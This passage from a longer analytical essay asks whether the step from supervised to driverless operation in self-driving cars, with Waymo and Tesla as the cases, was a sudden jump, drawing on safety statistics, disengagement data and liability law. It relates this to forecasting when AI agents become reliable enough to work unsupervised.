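Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that a success curve of this kind can't show whether the failure rate falls during a task, however precisely the curve is measured. Repeated attempts at the same task can help. If the rate is constant within each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry the same risk as one attempt at a two-hour task. The task length at which there is a 50% chance that both attempts succeed should then be exactly half the ordinary horizon. It should be less than half if the rate falls during a task, and more than half if it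 rises.

When Zhao applied this idea to METR's data, he found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For the five strongest models in the older version of the data, the results suggested a rising rate. The results from the newer data were less consistent, and the effect disappeared for the strongest models when the analysis included only tasks on which METR had timed people. The results also depend on assumptions that can't be checked with these data, such as that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length. Errors may compound as a task goes on, or longer tasks may get harder for agents faster than they do for people. Finding out which would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

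The time a task takes people may also be an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This matters for the table of waiting times because it relies on much longer horizons. On Ord's first model, an agent that does eight-hour tasks with 99.9% reliability would have a 50% horizon of about 5,500 hours, or nearly three years of full-time work, and nobody knows whether a tenfold increase means the same thing at that length.

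Testers could instead measure high reliability directly, on tasks of the length they care about. By the 3/*N* rule, showing a 99% success rate takes about 300 tasks without a failure, and 99.9% takes about 3,000. METR's public suite has 228 tasks, so passing all of them would only show a failure rate below about 1.3%. Repeating a task adds little if the agent always passes it or always fails it. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon, and adds that a few broken tasks could distort the result. Even the 50% horizon is uncertain for strong models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives one of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ord's first model would convert that interval into a 99% horizon between 5 minutes and nearly an hour.

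Time horizons also count every failure equally, as assisted evaluation does. An agent that gives up and says it couldn't finish scores the same as one that deletes a customer's records. But when a supervisor can leave depends mainly on the rate of harm, as it does with driverless cars.

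## What progress under supervision told forecasters about driverless cars

Nobody knows yet how long AI agents will take to become reliable enough to work without supervision. Two companies have already removed the driver from their cars, in different ways, so their histories offer a test of premise 4, that the last step took much longer than the earlier ones suggested. The test requires the dates, some evidence that the cars were ready, and whatever a forecaster could have measured beforehand.

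### Two timelines

Google started its self-driving project in 2009 and spun it out as Waymo in 2016, according to Carrier Management (2025). Waymo began testing cars with nobody in the driver's seat near Phoenix in 2017 and opened a driverless service to the public there in October 2020.

Tesla began selling a "full self-driving" option in 2016, but owners have had to supervise the software. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026), Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety monitor on board. It began removing the monitors in January 2026.

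| | Waymo | Tesla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 2009, as a Google project | 2016, when "full self-driving" went on sale |
| First public rides with nobody aboard to take over | October 2020 | January 2026 |
| Time taken | About 11 years | About 9 years |
| First million driverless miles | Early 2023 | Early September 2026 |
| Latest total | 271.3 million (June 2026) | About 3.1 million (mid-October 2026) |

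The two durations can't be compared fairly, because Tesla was already selling driver assistance before 2016 and could use a decade of advances in machine learning that Google's engineers didn't have in 2009.

Tesla moved to unsupervised driving gradually at first. Seven months after the first monitors left, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, could report only that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without them. On 22 July, Tesla reported a total of 380,000 unsupervised miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). It announced its millionth unsupervised mile on 3 September (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*) and had tripled that total by 18 October.

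On 2 December Tesla claimed 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that the company didn't say whether these included supervised rides or testing. If all 10 million were unsupervised, the fleet must have averaged nearly 1.1 million miles a week since mid-October, about twice its best week before then. That is possible for a fleet growing this fast, but the figure can't be added to the earlier series until we know which miles it includes.

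Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said in October that the race with Waymo "was never a real contest", in response to a chart that put weekly driverless miles in Austin at 438,000 for Tesla and 406,000 for Waymo. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, pointed out that the chart compared Tesla's latest and best week with Waymo's weekly average for April to June, the latest period for which Waymo had published data. Nationally, Tesla drove 558,000 miles in its best week, while Waymo averaged 3.9 million a week.

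These totals are a poor measure of technical progress because a company can multiply its mileage by buying more cars. Waymo's driverless taxis in California drove less than half a million miles a month until mid-2024, then reached nearly five million by September 2025, according to Our World in Data's *Track driverless taxi usage in California*. The cars didn't become ten times more reliable over the same period. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Waymo had 3,500 vehicles and provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 cities.

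### Whether the cars were ready

A company can remove the driver too early, so the date it does so marks the end of the last step only if its cars are safe without one. There is now strong evidence that Waymo's are. Waymo compares its driverless cars with human drivers on surface streets in the same cities, and adjusts for the areas where its cars drive most. Its figures up to June 2026 cover all crashes, whoever was at fault.

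| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The bottom row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. The improvement varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404, and 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of the remaining injury crashes.

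People don't report every crash, so Waymo assumes that police records miss 32% of injury crashes and raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%. The other two rows have no such correction, which probably favours the human drivers. Waymo also groups deaths with serious injuries, so the table doesn't show how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

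Outside researchers found a smaller but still large difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than for human drivers, according to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). The exception was Austin, where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers but had driven very little by then. Waymo's own figures for Austin, now based on 21 million miles, show 84% fewer injury crashes.

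Tesla's record is much shorter and harder to interpret. Its robotaxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly their first 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles, by the estimate in Fortune (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) set that figure beside three human rates:

- one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles, which makes Tesla about nine times worse
- one crash of any kind every 200,000 miles, including an estimate of unreported ones, which makes it 3.5 times worse
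- one minor collision every 229,000 miles, Tesla's own figure for typical drivers, which makes it four times worse

None of these is a close match, because robotaxi companies have to report very minor contact. The nine crashes up to November 2025 that Electrek listed include hitting an animal and a collision while backing up at 6 miles per hour. The mileage is also uncertain, since Electrek read about 500,000 miles by November from Tesla's chart, while Fortune gave 700,000 paid miles. David Zipper of MIT, quoted in Fortune (2026), said nobody yet knew whether a robotaxi trip was more or less likely to end in a crash than an equivalent trip with a human driver. Still, the early Tesla figures were not good evidence for removing the monitors.

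Tesla published its first safety report on the driverless service on 22 October 2026. According to an automatically generated summary by the Chinese news site DoNews, *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026), the cars drove 4.99 million kilometres (3.1 million miles) in seven cities with no injuries, no airbag deployments and no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists. Tesla estimates from police data that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four airbag deployments over the same distance.

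By the 3/*N* rule, a record with no injury crashes rules out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would have produced more than about three. If the benchmark of nine is fair, the cars in Tesla's small fleet therefore have less than a third of the human rate of injury crashes. The record doesn't show whether Tesla is as safe as Waymo, whose cars would have had about two injury crashes over that distance. It is also weak evidence about the worst crashes, since at Waymo's benchmark rate human drivers would have caused fewer than one serious injury or death in 3.1 million miles.

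The benchmark may not be fair, because Tesla's service ran only from 6 a.m. to midnight, avoiding the small hours, when more people drive drunk or tired. The comparison also depends on which crashes the report counts. The Cybercab, Tesla's two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, had eight crashes in the two months after its Austin launch, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened while the car was operating without a driver, at about 5 miles per hour or less. The two crashes with reported injuries happened at higher speeds during tests with a test driver, so they wouldn't appear in a count of passenger service without monitors.

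### What a forecaster could have measured

Before a company removes the driver, the obvious thing to track is how far its cars go between interventions. California made this possible by requiring companies that test self-driving cars there to report their disengagements every year. A disengagement is any time the technology fails or the test driver has to take over for safety. The figures below are rounded and come from Waymo's filings with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. Waymo was still part of Google when it made the first filing, which covers 14 months.

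| Report for | Test miles in California | Interventions | Miles per intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2015 | 424,000 | 341 | 1,200 |
| 2016 | 636,000 | 124 | 5,100 |
| 2017 | 353,000 | 63 | 5,600 |
| 2018 | 1.27 million | 114 | 11,200 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | 13,200 |
| 2020 | 629,000 | 21 | 29,900 |
| 2021 | 2.33 million | 292 | 8,000 |

Between 2015 and 2020 the distance grew 24-fold, or about one more nine of reliability every three and a half years. The growth was steady enough to look like a trend, and Waymo opened its public driverless service in 2020. But a forecaster also needed to know what distance would be enough for driverless service.

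Most interventions are precautions. Google replayed its 2015 interventions in simulation and judged that the car would have hit something in only 13 of the 341, or about one in 26. Suppose the target was the human rate of one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. If the share stayed at one in 26, the cars would need to go about 19,000 miles between interventions, rather than the 500,000 they would need if every intervention prevented such a crash.

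The forecast also depends on which years supply the trend.

| Assumption | Miles per intervention needed | Forecast from the 2015–2016 trend | Forecast from the 2016–2018 trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Every intervention prevents a crash | 500,000 | 2019 | 2028 |
| One in 26 prevents a crash | 19,000 | 2017 | 2019 |

The actual date, 2020, falls inside this range, but a range of 11 years is too wide to be very useful as a forecast. A forecaster who used the later trend and Google's simulation result would have come within about a year of the actual date. Another who used the same public filings and the same trend but ignored the simulations would have been eight years too late.

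In 2021, the first full year after Waymo opened its driverless service, its distance between interventions fell by almost three-quarters. This was most likely because it moved much of its testing to San Francisco, where the streets are harder to drive. The filings also left out the Phoenix area, where Waymo first ran cars without a driver, so the best public data on the leading company did not cover the operating domain that mattered for forecasting driverless service.

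Intervention rates were even less reliable for comparing companies. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, writing in May 2019, cited a report that Uber was aiming for one intervention every 13 miles and was far from reaching it. Waymo reported one every 11,200 miles for 2018. Waymo was surely ahead, but the 860-fold gap probably also reflects what each company counted. California's rule leaves a company some room to decide whether a takeover was necessary for safety, and because the figures are public, it has a reason to decide that many weren't. It could also improve its figure by testing on easier streets, or by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous.

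There is no official series for Tesla, because California's rule doesn't cover Level 2 systems. The nearest substitute is a crowd-sourced tracker where owners submit their own drives. They choose the routes and decide what counts as an intervention, and people who enjoy testing the software may not drive like other owners. The tracker's host, Martinez, told Fortune (2025) in July 2025 that the system worked most of the time but still ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road far too regularly. Martinez saw no sign of the near-flawless performance that a robotaxi service would need. Tesla began removing its monitors six months later.

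In November 2025, however, Tesla said that owners using its supervised software drove about 5 million miles between major collisions (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). That is nearly 90 times the 57,000 miles between crashes of its robotaxis, which also had a person on board to catch errors. Most of the gap must come from the owners' motorway miles and from counting only major collisions for owners but nearly any contact for robotaxis. Forecasters needed the failure rate of the software alone, which neither figure gives.

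The owners' record has since become harder to interpret. By Motorhead's count of the federal reports, crashes with airbag deployments in Teslas using driver assistance rose to 414 off the highway and 536 on it in the first nine months of 2026, about 2.7 times as many as a year earlier. Motorhead argues that crashes rose faster than miles. City driving also grew from 36% to 42% of the miles in Tesla's own reports, and a shift towards harder streets can raise the average crash rate even while the software improves on every kind of street. But highway crashes also rose, by 160%, so drivers may also be paying less attention, or the software may have got worse at something, and the totals can't distinguish between these explanations.

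### Forecasts and their outcomes

Few of the best-known forecasts were based on a published trend. Brooks quoted a list of Musk's promises from the American magazine The Ringer in *AGI Has Been Delayed* and added his own prediction. A reader's comment under the post collected forecasts by Chris Urmson, who had led Google's project and by then ran the self-driving company Aurora.

| Who and when | Forecast | Outcome |
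| --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, 2015 | "Complete autonomy" for Teslas by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by 2017 | Wrong |
| Musk, 2017 | Owners can safely sleep in their cars in about two years | Wrong |
| Musk, 2019 | A million cars in 2020 that nobody needs to watch | Wrong |
| Brooks, 2019 | No driverless Tesla taxis at the end of 2020 | Right |
| Urmson, 2019 | Small deployments within five years | Right |
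| Urmson, 2019 | Tens of thousands of vehicles over the next five years | Wrong |

Musk's forecasts were far too optimistic. Tesla's first rides without a monitor came about nine years after his 2017 date for full autonomy, and only in chosen areas. The robotaxi fleet has now passed 1,300 vehicles, according to Kothari, or about 0.1% of the million Musk promised for 2020. The software in customers' own cars still has "Supervised" in its name.

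Brooks set three conditions for a driverless taxi: no safety driver, paying members of the public who choose the destination, and ordinary streets with human-driven traffic. In May 2019 he wrote that no trial on public roads had met even the first. Kai-Fu Lee, an investor and AI enthusiast, agreed with him that Tesla's million robotaxis would not appear. Brooks was right about Tesla, but Waymo met his three conditions 17 months later. He could still object that Waymo's cars served only part of one metropolitan area, because he also thought a real driverless taxi should go anywhere an ordinary taxi can.

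Urmson was better at forecasting when driverless services would start than how quickly they would spread. He had once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son wouldn't need a driving licence. The first public service did start that year, but the cars were far from common. By 2019 he expected them to spread over the next 30 to 50 years, with tens of thousands across the industry by 2024. He was right about small deployments, but even in June 2026 Waymo's fleet was far short of that number.

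These missed dates support premise 4 if "suggested" refers to what executives concluded from impressive supervised driving. They are weaker evidence that the measured rate of progress misled anyone. Musk had a car company to promote, and his dates were much earlier than any published failure rate could justify. Waymo's filings, which gave the best available rate, were consistent with almost any date from 2017 to 2028. So the record shows that people were overconfident about the last step, but not that Waymo's progress slowed unexpectedly at that step. The public data on Tesla are too poor to tell whether its progress did.

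Musk later gave a mileage threshold for safe unsupervised driving instead of a date. Tesla reached it in May 2026, with 10 billion miles driven on its supervised software, according to Hawkins's *Tesla hits Musk’s threshold for ‘safe unsupervised’ driving*. Hawkins took the threshold to mean that every customer would get unsupervised driving once Tesla reached it, but they didn't. A company's total supervised miles indicate how much data it has, but they don't measure how often its software fails.

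Progress under supervision also misled pessimists. In October 2025 Karpathy said that self-driving was "not even near done". By "done" he meant self-driving so widespread that people no longer need a licence, and by that standard he is still right. An essay that drew on his interview later that year went further. It argued that Tesla had ideal conditions for turning huge amounts of supervised driving into a driverless car but had failed, and that Waymo was therefore also unlikely to succeed by expanding. Its author saw no technical purpose in Tesla's robotaxi trial.

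Tesla removed the first monitors within weeks or months of that essay. According to Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, Waymo was still calling the route from driver assistance to full self-driving a "false summit" in August 2026, when Tesla's cars were approaching their millionth mile with nobody aboard to take over. The essay was right that Waymo's cars couldn't drive everywhere and relied on remote staff. But it wrongly treated years of slow improvement under supervision as evidence that the cars would never be good enough for a limited set of streets.

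## In what sense the step to driverless operation was a jump

Removing the driver changes what the car must be able to do, what evidence its maker needs, who is responsible for a crash, and what a ride costs to provide. Any one of these could have jumped while the others changed gradually.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, offers a useful measure in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015). It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have predicted, and measures it in years. Suppose a technology scored 600 points five years ago, had been gaining two points a year, and scores 800 today. Gaining those 200 points would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took only five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as substantial and anything over 100 as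 large.

Jumps that big are uncommon. The group picked 38 trends that seemed likely to contain such a jump and found a substantial discontinuity in 20. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the earlier trend in energy released per unit weight of explosive. Between 1984 and 2018, the best chess programs were never ten years ahead of their earlier trend.

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* has a rule that matters for cars, which is that catching up to expected progress doesn't count as a discontinuity. If nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress arrives at once, the discontinuity is zero.

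AI Impacts was looking for progress that came early, whereas according to premise 4 driverless cars came late. The same subtraction works for both. If the technology had advanced only from 600 to 602 points in those five years, it would have made one year's progress in five, and the result would be 1 − 5 = −4. If premise 4 is right, the result for driverless cars is negative, so someone can believe both that the last step was very long and that there was never a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense.

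### The machine's skill

Waymo's California filings contain enough data points to try this. The table below shows the trend in miles between interventions from those filings, assuming exponential growth and recalculated each year from 2015 onwards.

| Year | Miles per intervention | Years of earlier progress gained that year | Ahead of or behind the trend |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 5,600 | 0.1 | 0.9 years behind |
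| 2018 | 11,200 | 0.9 | 0.1 years behind |
| 2019 | 13,200 | 0.2 | 0.8 years behind |
| 2020 | 29,900 | 1.4 | 0.4 years ahead |

In 2020, the year Waymo opened its driverless service to the public, its test cars were about five months ahead of the trend in miles between interventions. They would have had to go nearly 9 million miles between interventions to be ten years ahead. If the trend starts in 2016, they were still only 1.6 years ahead.

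Nothing in these figures looks like a leap, though interventions are a poor measure of skill, as already explained, and a ten-year threshold suits technologies with long histories better than one with six annual reports. A two-year surprise would still have mattered a great deal to anyone planning a taxi business.

The number of driverless rides did jump from none to some. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* sets such jumps aside because every new thing begins with one. For example, the first scooter of a new model represents infinitely many years of progress in the number of those scooters.

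Smooth progress can still cause a sudden change in use. AI Impacts gives the example of boats that improve a little every year until one can reach the next island.

Some kinds of safety could also jump. A car must be good enough at every driving skill before anyone can let it drive alone, so by then it may be far better than people at some of them, such as noticing bicycles, as AI Impacts suggested. Waymo's record is similarly uneven. Its cars have had far fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had, but their advantage in rear-end crashes is much smaller. Carmakers can make the jump smaller by giving human drivers some of the machine's abilities early, as they do with automatic emergency braking.

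### Waymo's "false summit"

Waymo argues that a company cannot reach driverless operation just by improving a supervised system. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, calls that route "a false summit", a peak that looks like the top until the climber gets there. It says full autonomy needs a system built for the purpose and tested on closed courses, along with several other things that driver assistance may lack.

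One is extra sensors. Cameras can read signs and traffic-light colours. Lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, maps the shape of the surroundings, and radar tracks speed and works through heavy rain, fog and dust. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice-president, told the news site Axios that visibility was far better with all three than when engineers left any out (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*).

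Another is an independent checking layer. In Waymo's cars, a separate AI system checks each proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and blocks any path that violates them or risks a collision. Some of Waymo's competitors use "end-to-end" systems, in which one neural network turns raw sensor data directly into steering commands. Waymo tried this and concluded that such a system couldn't meet the company's safety standard at the scale of its service.

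The checking layer may be less independent than it sounds. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving*, the model that proposes the paths also produces signals for checking them. If that model mistook a barrier for a shadow, the checking layer might make the same mistake.

The last requirement, experience with nobody aboard, is the most relevant to forecasting. Waymo argues that driverless operation reveals situations that humans or simulations "might unconsciously smooth over". For example, if a car hesitates at a blocked junction and the test driver takes the wheel, the engineers never see what the car would have done next, or whether it could have got itself out. They can continue the scene in a simulator, but they have to guess how other road users would have reacted.

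If many faults stay hidden in this way, a trend measured under supervision will leave them out, and the last step will take longer than the trend suggests. That would be a good explanation for premise 4. Waymo hasn't said how many of its serious faults were discovered only after the driver was removed, which is the figure needed to test this explanation.

Waymo also has a commercial interest in the answer. Axios observed that the standards Waymo wants regulators and rivals to adopt favour a company with a long head start and a lot of driverless data. If cameras and a single large network are enough, newer competitors can skip much of what Waymo spent over 15 years building. This interest is a reason to want the evidence, though Waymo is also one of the few companies with the experience to know.

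### Tesla's position

Tesla had argued the opposite a month earlier. On its July 2026 earnings call (Tesla, 2026), Ashok Elluswamy, its vice-president of AI, said that "so-called experts" had always claimed that safe driving needed lidar, radar and detailed maps. He cited 380,000 unsupervised miles in six cities with "zero notable incidents" as proof that cameras were enough.

The record was too short for that conclusion. By the 3/*N* rule, 380,000 miles without an injury crash only rules out rates above about 8 per million miles, and the human rate in Waymo's comparison is 3.77. Cars that had injury crashes as often as human drivers would have had about a one in four chance of driving that far without one. The 3.1 million miles that Tesla reported in October are much better evidence.

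Musk had been less careful in December 2025. When Jeff Dean of Google pointed out that Tesla had driven nowhere near Waymo's 96 million miles with only passengers aboard, Musk replied that Waymo "never really had a chance against Tesla", according to CleanTechnica's *The Tesla vs. Waymo Battle Rages on with New Comments* (2025).

By November 2026 Tesla was carrying passengers without safety staff on board in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi沃斯堡上线，无安全员服务开启* (2026). The software was developed from Tesla's supervised driving product. Elluswamy said the robotaxis ran early builds of that product's next version, and that the same models would drive Tesla's ordinary cars and the Cybercab.

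Tesla's success shows that a company can move from supervised to driverless operation, and that a car can carry passengers on its own without lidar, so strong readings of the false-summit claim are wrong. But the move still took Tesla about nine years from the launch of "full self-driving", and its success doesn't show that its cars are as safe as Waymo's. To measure an injury rate as low as Waymo's to within 20%, Tesla would need data on about 96 injury crashes, which at that rate would take more than 140 million miles of driving.

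A defender of Waymo could reply that Tesla did more than improve its driver assistance. It chose particular streets, ran for months with monitors, kept remote staff, and has since collected driverless miles. All of that is true, and it fits a weaker version of Waymo's claim, that supervised driving alone isn't enough to reach driverless operation. But no result could prove the stronger version wrong if any driver-assistance system that succeeds is then counted as "purpose-built". Lambert, who considers Waymo well ahead, admitted not knowing whether Waymo was right.

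### The evidence

The step to driverless operation was a jump in the evidence a company needs. A company can collect direct evidence about driverless cars only after it removes the driver, so it has to rely on indirect evidence for the first ones.

Waymo says it uses "closed-loop" simulations, in which other vehicles react to the simulated car. If the car brakes for a driver who cuts across three lanes, the vehicles behind it brake too. In the simplest kind of simulation, which replays recorded traffic, those vehicles would carry on as before. A second AI system, the "Critic", then looks for bad driving in the simulated miles and in the millions of real miles the fleet covers each week. Human experts make the final decision on whether a system is ready.

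According to its post on demonstrably safe AI, Waymo built the driver, the simulator and the Critic from the same underlying model. This lets Waymo share improvements among them quickly, but all three could also have the same weaknesses. If the model fails to recognize that a row of cones closes a lane, the simulator may render the scene badly and the Critic may not flag any problem.

The requirement is hardest to meet for the first driverless cars. Waymo's driverless mileage now far exceeds the manual driving it learned from. When it opens in another city, it can start from a direct record of how its cars behave without a driver, so it doesn't have to repeat most of the jump in evidence.

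### Who answers for a crash

National and state laws, not the driving standard, assign legal blame. These laws differ, but blame usually falls on whoever had the duty to watch the road.

| Level | Who usually answers for how the car drives | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | The person in the driver's seat | A victim may also sue the maker over a defect |
| 3 | The maker, while the system is driving | The person may be to blame after ignoring a request to take over |
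| 4 | The company behind the system or service | The owner may still have duties, such as maintenance and insurance |

The clearest jump is in the first row, which Tesla's documents illustrate. Each time Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026) mentions its supervised software, a footnote explains that a driver must actively supervise it and that it "does not make the vehicle autonomous". Even if the software became ten times safer, the driver would still be responsible for watching it. That duty ends on the day Tesla removes the driver, and the company then has nobody in the car to share responsibility with.

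The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes the jump a legal threshold without using the levels. Ministers can authorize a vehicle as self-driving only if it can drive itself safely and legally while no one is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A Level 2 car can't qualify, however much of the journey it handles, because its driver has to monitor it.

Authorization changes the legal position of the person in the driver's seat, whom the act calls the "user-in-charge". Prosecutors can't charge that person over how the car drives while the system is on. Instead, the company that obtained the authorization answers to the regulator for the car's driving. The user-in-charge must still take over when the car gives a proper signal to do so, and remains responsible for matters such as insurance and children's seat belts. If a self-driving car injures someone, under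 a 2018 law the insurer pays the victim first and then recovers the money from whoever was at fault.

This is easier for the public to understand than six levels, since a car is either self-driving in law or it isn't. But the act still divides authorized cars into two kinds. Some need a user-in-charge and others can travel without one, under a licensed operator, which is much like the distinction between Levels 3 and 4. The act also defines its safety standard by comparison with "careful and competent human drivers", so someone still has to work out what failure rate that implies.

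Existing rules can add a further obstacle that better driving cannot remove. According to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, the US road safety agency sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified that the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, met federal safety standards.

### The driver's wage

A robotaxi with a safety monitor costs the company more than an ordinary taxi, because it pays for both the monitor and the self-driving equipment. Suppose a car earns $30 an hour in fares and costs $15 an hour to run, and each staff member costs $20 an hour.

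| Staffing | Staff cost per car, per hour | Profit per car, per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One monitor in every car | $20 | −$5 |
| One remote worker for every car | $20 | −$5 |
| One remote worker for every two cars | $10 | $5 |
| One remote worker for every ten cars | $2 | $13 |
| No staff | $0 | $15 |

These invented figures show why a company might expand slowly for years and then very fast. They also show that a company saves nothing by just moving the person monitoring each car to a desk. Most of the gain comes from sharing one worker among several cars. The number of cars a worker can look after depends on how often the cars get stuck, which can improve gradually. The business case can therefore change much less abruptly than the legal position.

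Tesla still depends on such workers. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Tesla's 2026 shareholder meeting* (2026) reports that Musk told shareholders on 3 December 2026 that staff move stuck cars remotely. He also said Tesla hadn't finished the software to let private owners do the same. Tesla planned to sell only "a few" Cybercabs that month.

AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt that thresholds like this produce jumps in overall value. If guns became a hundred times more useful once their bullets passed 500 metres per second, manufacturers who foresaw this would spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump without a jump in value for money. AI Impacts presents this as theory with little evidence, but it fits robotaxis reasonably well, since Waymo paid for more than a decade of development before it collected many fares. Profit per ride may have jumped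 without a similar jump in the return on the whole investment.

### Dividing the step by place

A company can remove the driver in one place at a time. Suppose it will accept one serious failure per million miles. Its car already achieves this in quiet suburbs, but fails every 100,000 miles in the city centre and every 10,000 miles on freeways. If the failure rate falls tenfold every two years, the company can open the suburbs now, the centre in two years and the freeways in four. A rival with an identical car that waits to launch everywhere at once will have no driverless passengers for four years, and will then appear to have made a sudden jump.

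Both companies that removed the driver expanded gradually. Waymo started near Phoenix and added cities, and Tesla is doing the same, although Elluswamy expects it to move on to whole states. Waymo's detailed maps help it validate a new area before carrying passengers there. Tesla doesn't use such maps, which should make expansion easier if its cars drive as well on unfamiliar streets.

The law can also cause a company to go driverless in some places before others. In July 2026 Tesla listed six metropolitan areas where it was expanding unsupervised rides, but in the San Francisco Bay Area it still used safety drivers, under a California charter-transport permit. A forecaster who looked only at California would have missed Tesla's move to unsupervised rides.

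Operating domains can also shrink. On 5 November 2026 three driverless Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). The same day, Waymo stopped its freeway rides in every market, including those outside California. It said the construction-zone incidents involved no injuries or collisions.

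Freeway rides had been available in only five of Waymo's 13 areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reported that this was the company's second halt to freeway rides in California that year, and the department said that similar incidents had happened in May. The incidents happened even though the cars had the lidar, the maps, the checking layer and more than 200 million driverless miles behind them, so Waymo's approach doesn't guarantee success in a new domain. Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it wouldn't have given much warning of problems on freeways.

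Freeways have no pedestrians or junctions, which makes them easy to automate with a driver present, and carmakers chose them for most of their early driver assistance. A driverless car, however, must also be able to stop safely when it meets a situation it can't handle, and a fast road with a closed shoulder has few places to do so. Freeways may therefore be the easiest roads for a supervised car but among the harder ones for a driverless car, so progress with supervised cars could be a misleading guide to progress with driverless ones.

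Permission to operate on freeways without a human in the driver's seat ended in a single day. Waymo has kept testing there with trained staff behind the wheel, and those cars are still Level 4 under the driving standard.

### Why nobody offers Level 5

If domains can grow gradually, a company might eventually cover every road that a competent person could drive, and reach Level 5. In October 2026, Tesla promised unsupervised driving in customers' own cars in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). In December, Musk said he was "99% confident" that Tesla's unsupervised driving would work everywhere on Earth in 2027 (Ehsan, 2026, *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*). Musk's earlier predictions are a good reason for doubt, and even a car that worked in every country would fall short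 of Level 5 if it did not operate in rain that people can drive in.

The remaining roads are probably the least worthwhile for a taxi company to add, since it can serve most of its likely customers without them. A flooded track or an unmarked mountain pass takes a lot of engineering and brings in few fares. A fleet might also need years to collect enough miles there to learn anything about rare failures. Remote staff and recovery trucks are far away.

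A private owner has more use for a car that goes everywhere, which may be why Tesla, which sells cars, makes the boldest promises. The standard requires no test, so Tesla could call a car Level 5 if it had designed the car for that. But it would be telling buyers that they never had to be ready to drive, on any road and in any weather fit for driving, and it would be responsible for what happened when they believed it.

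## Which causes of the jump AI agents share

Agents do too many kinds of work for premise 5 to be simply true or false. The best short case against it is in Christiano's *Self-driving car bets* (2023), which the AI safety researcher wrote just after losing about a dozen bets on driverless taxis. Christiano argued that driving depends unusually heavily on vigilance, even for people. Most minutes are easy, and the important part is not making mistakes in the rare ones that aren't. "Most jobs aren't like that!" he wrote. Software engineers can write tests and think their code over, so they don't have to make a long series of quick judgements without checking any of them.

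He is right about most jobs, but companies also want agents for some of the others.

| What made driverless operation hard | Agent work that shares it | Agent work that mostly doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
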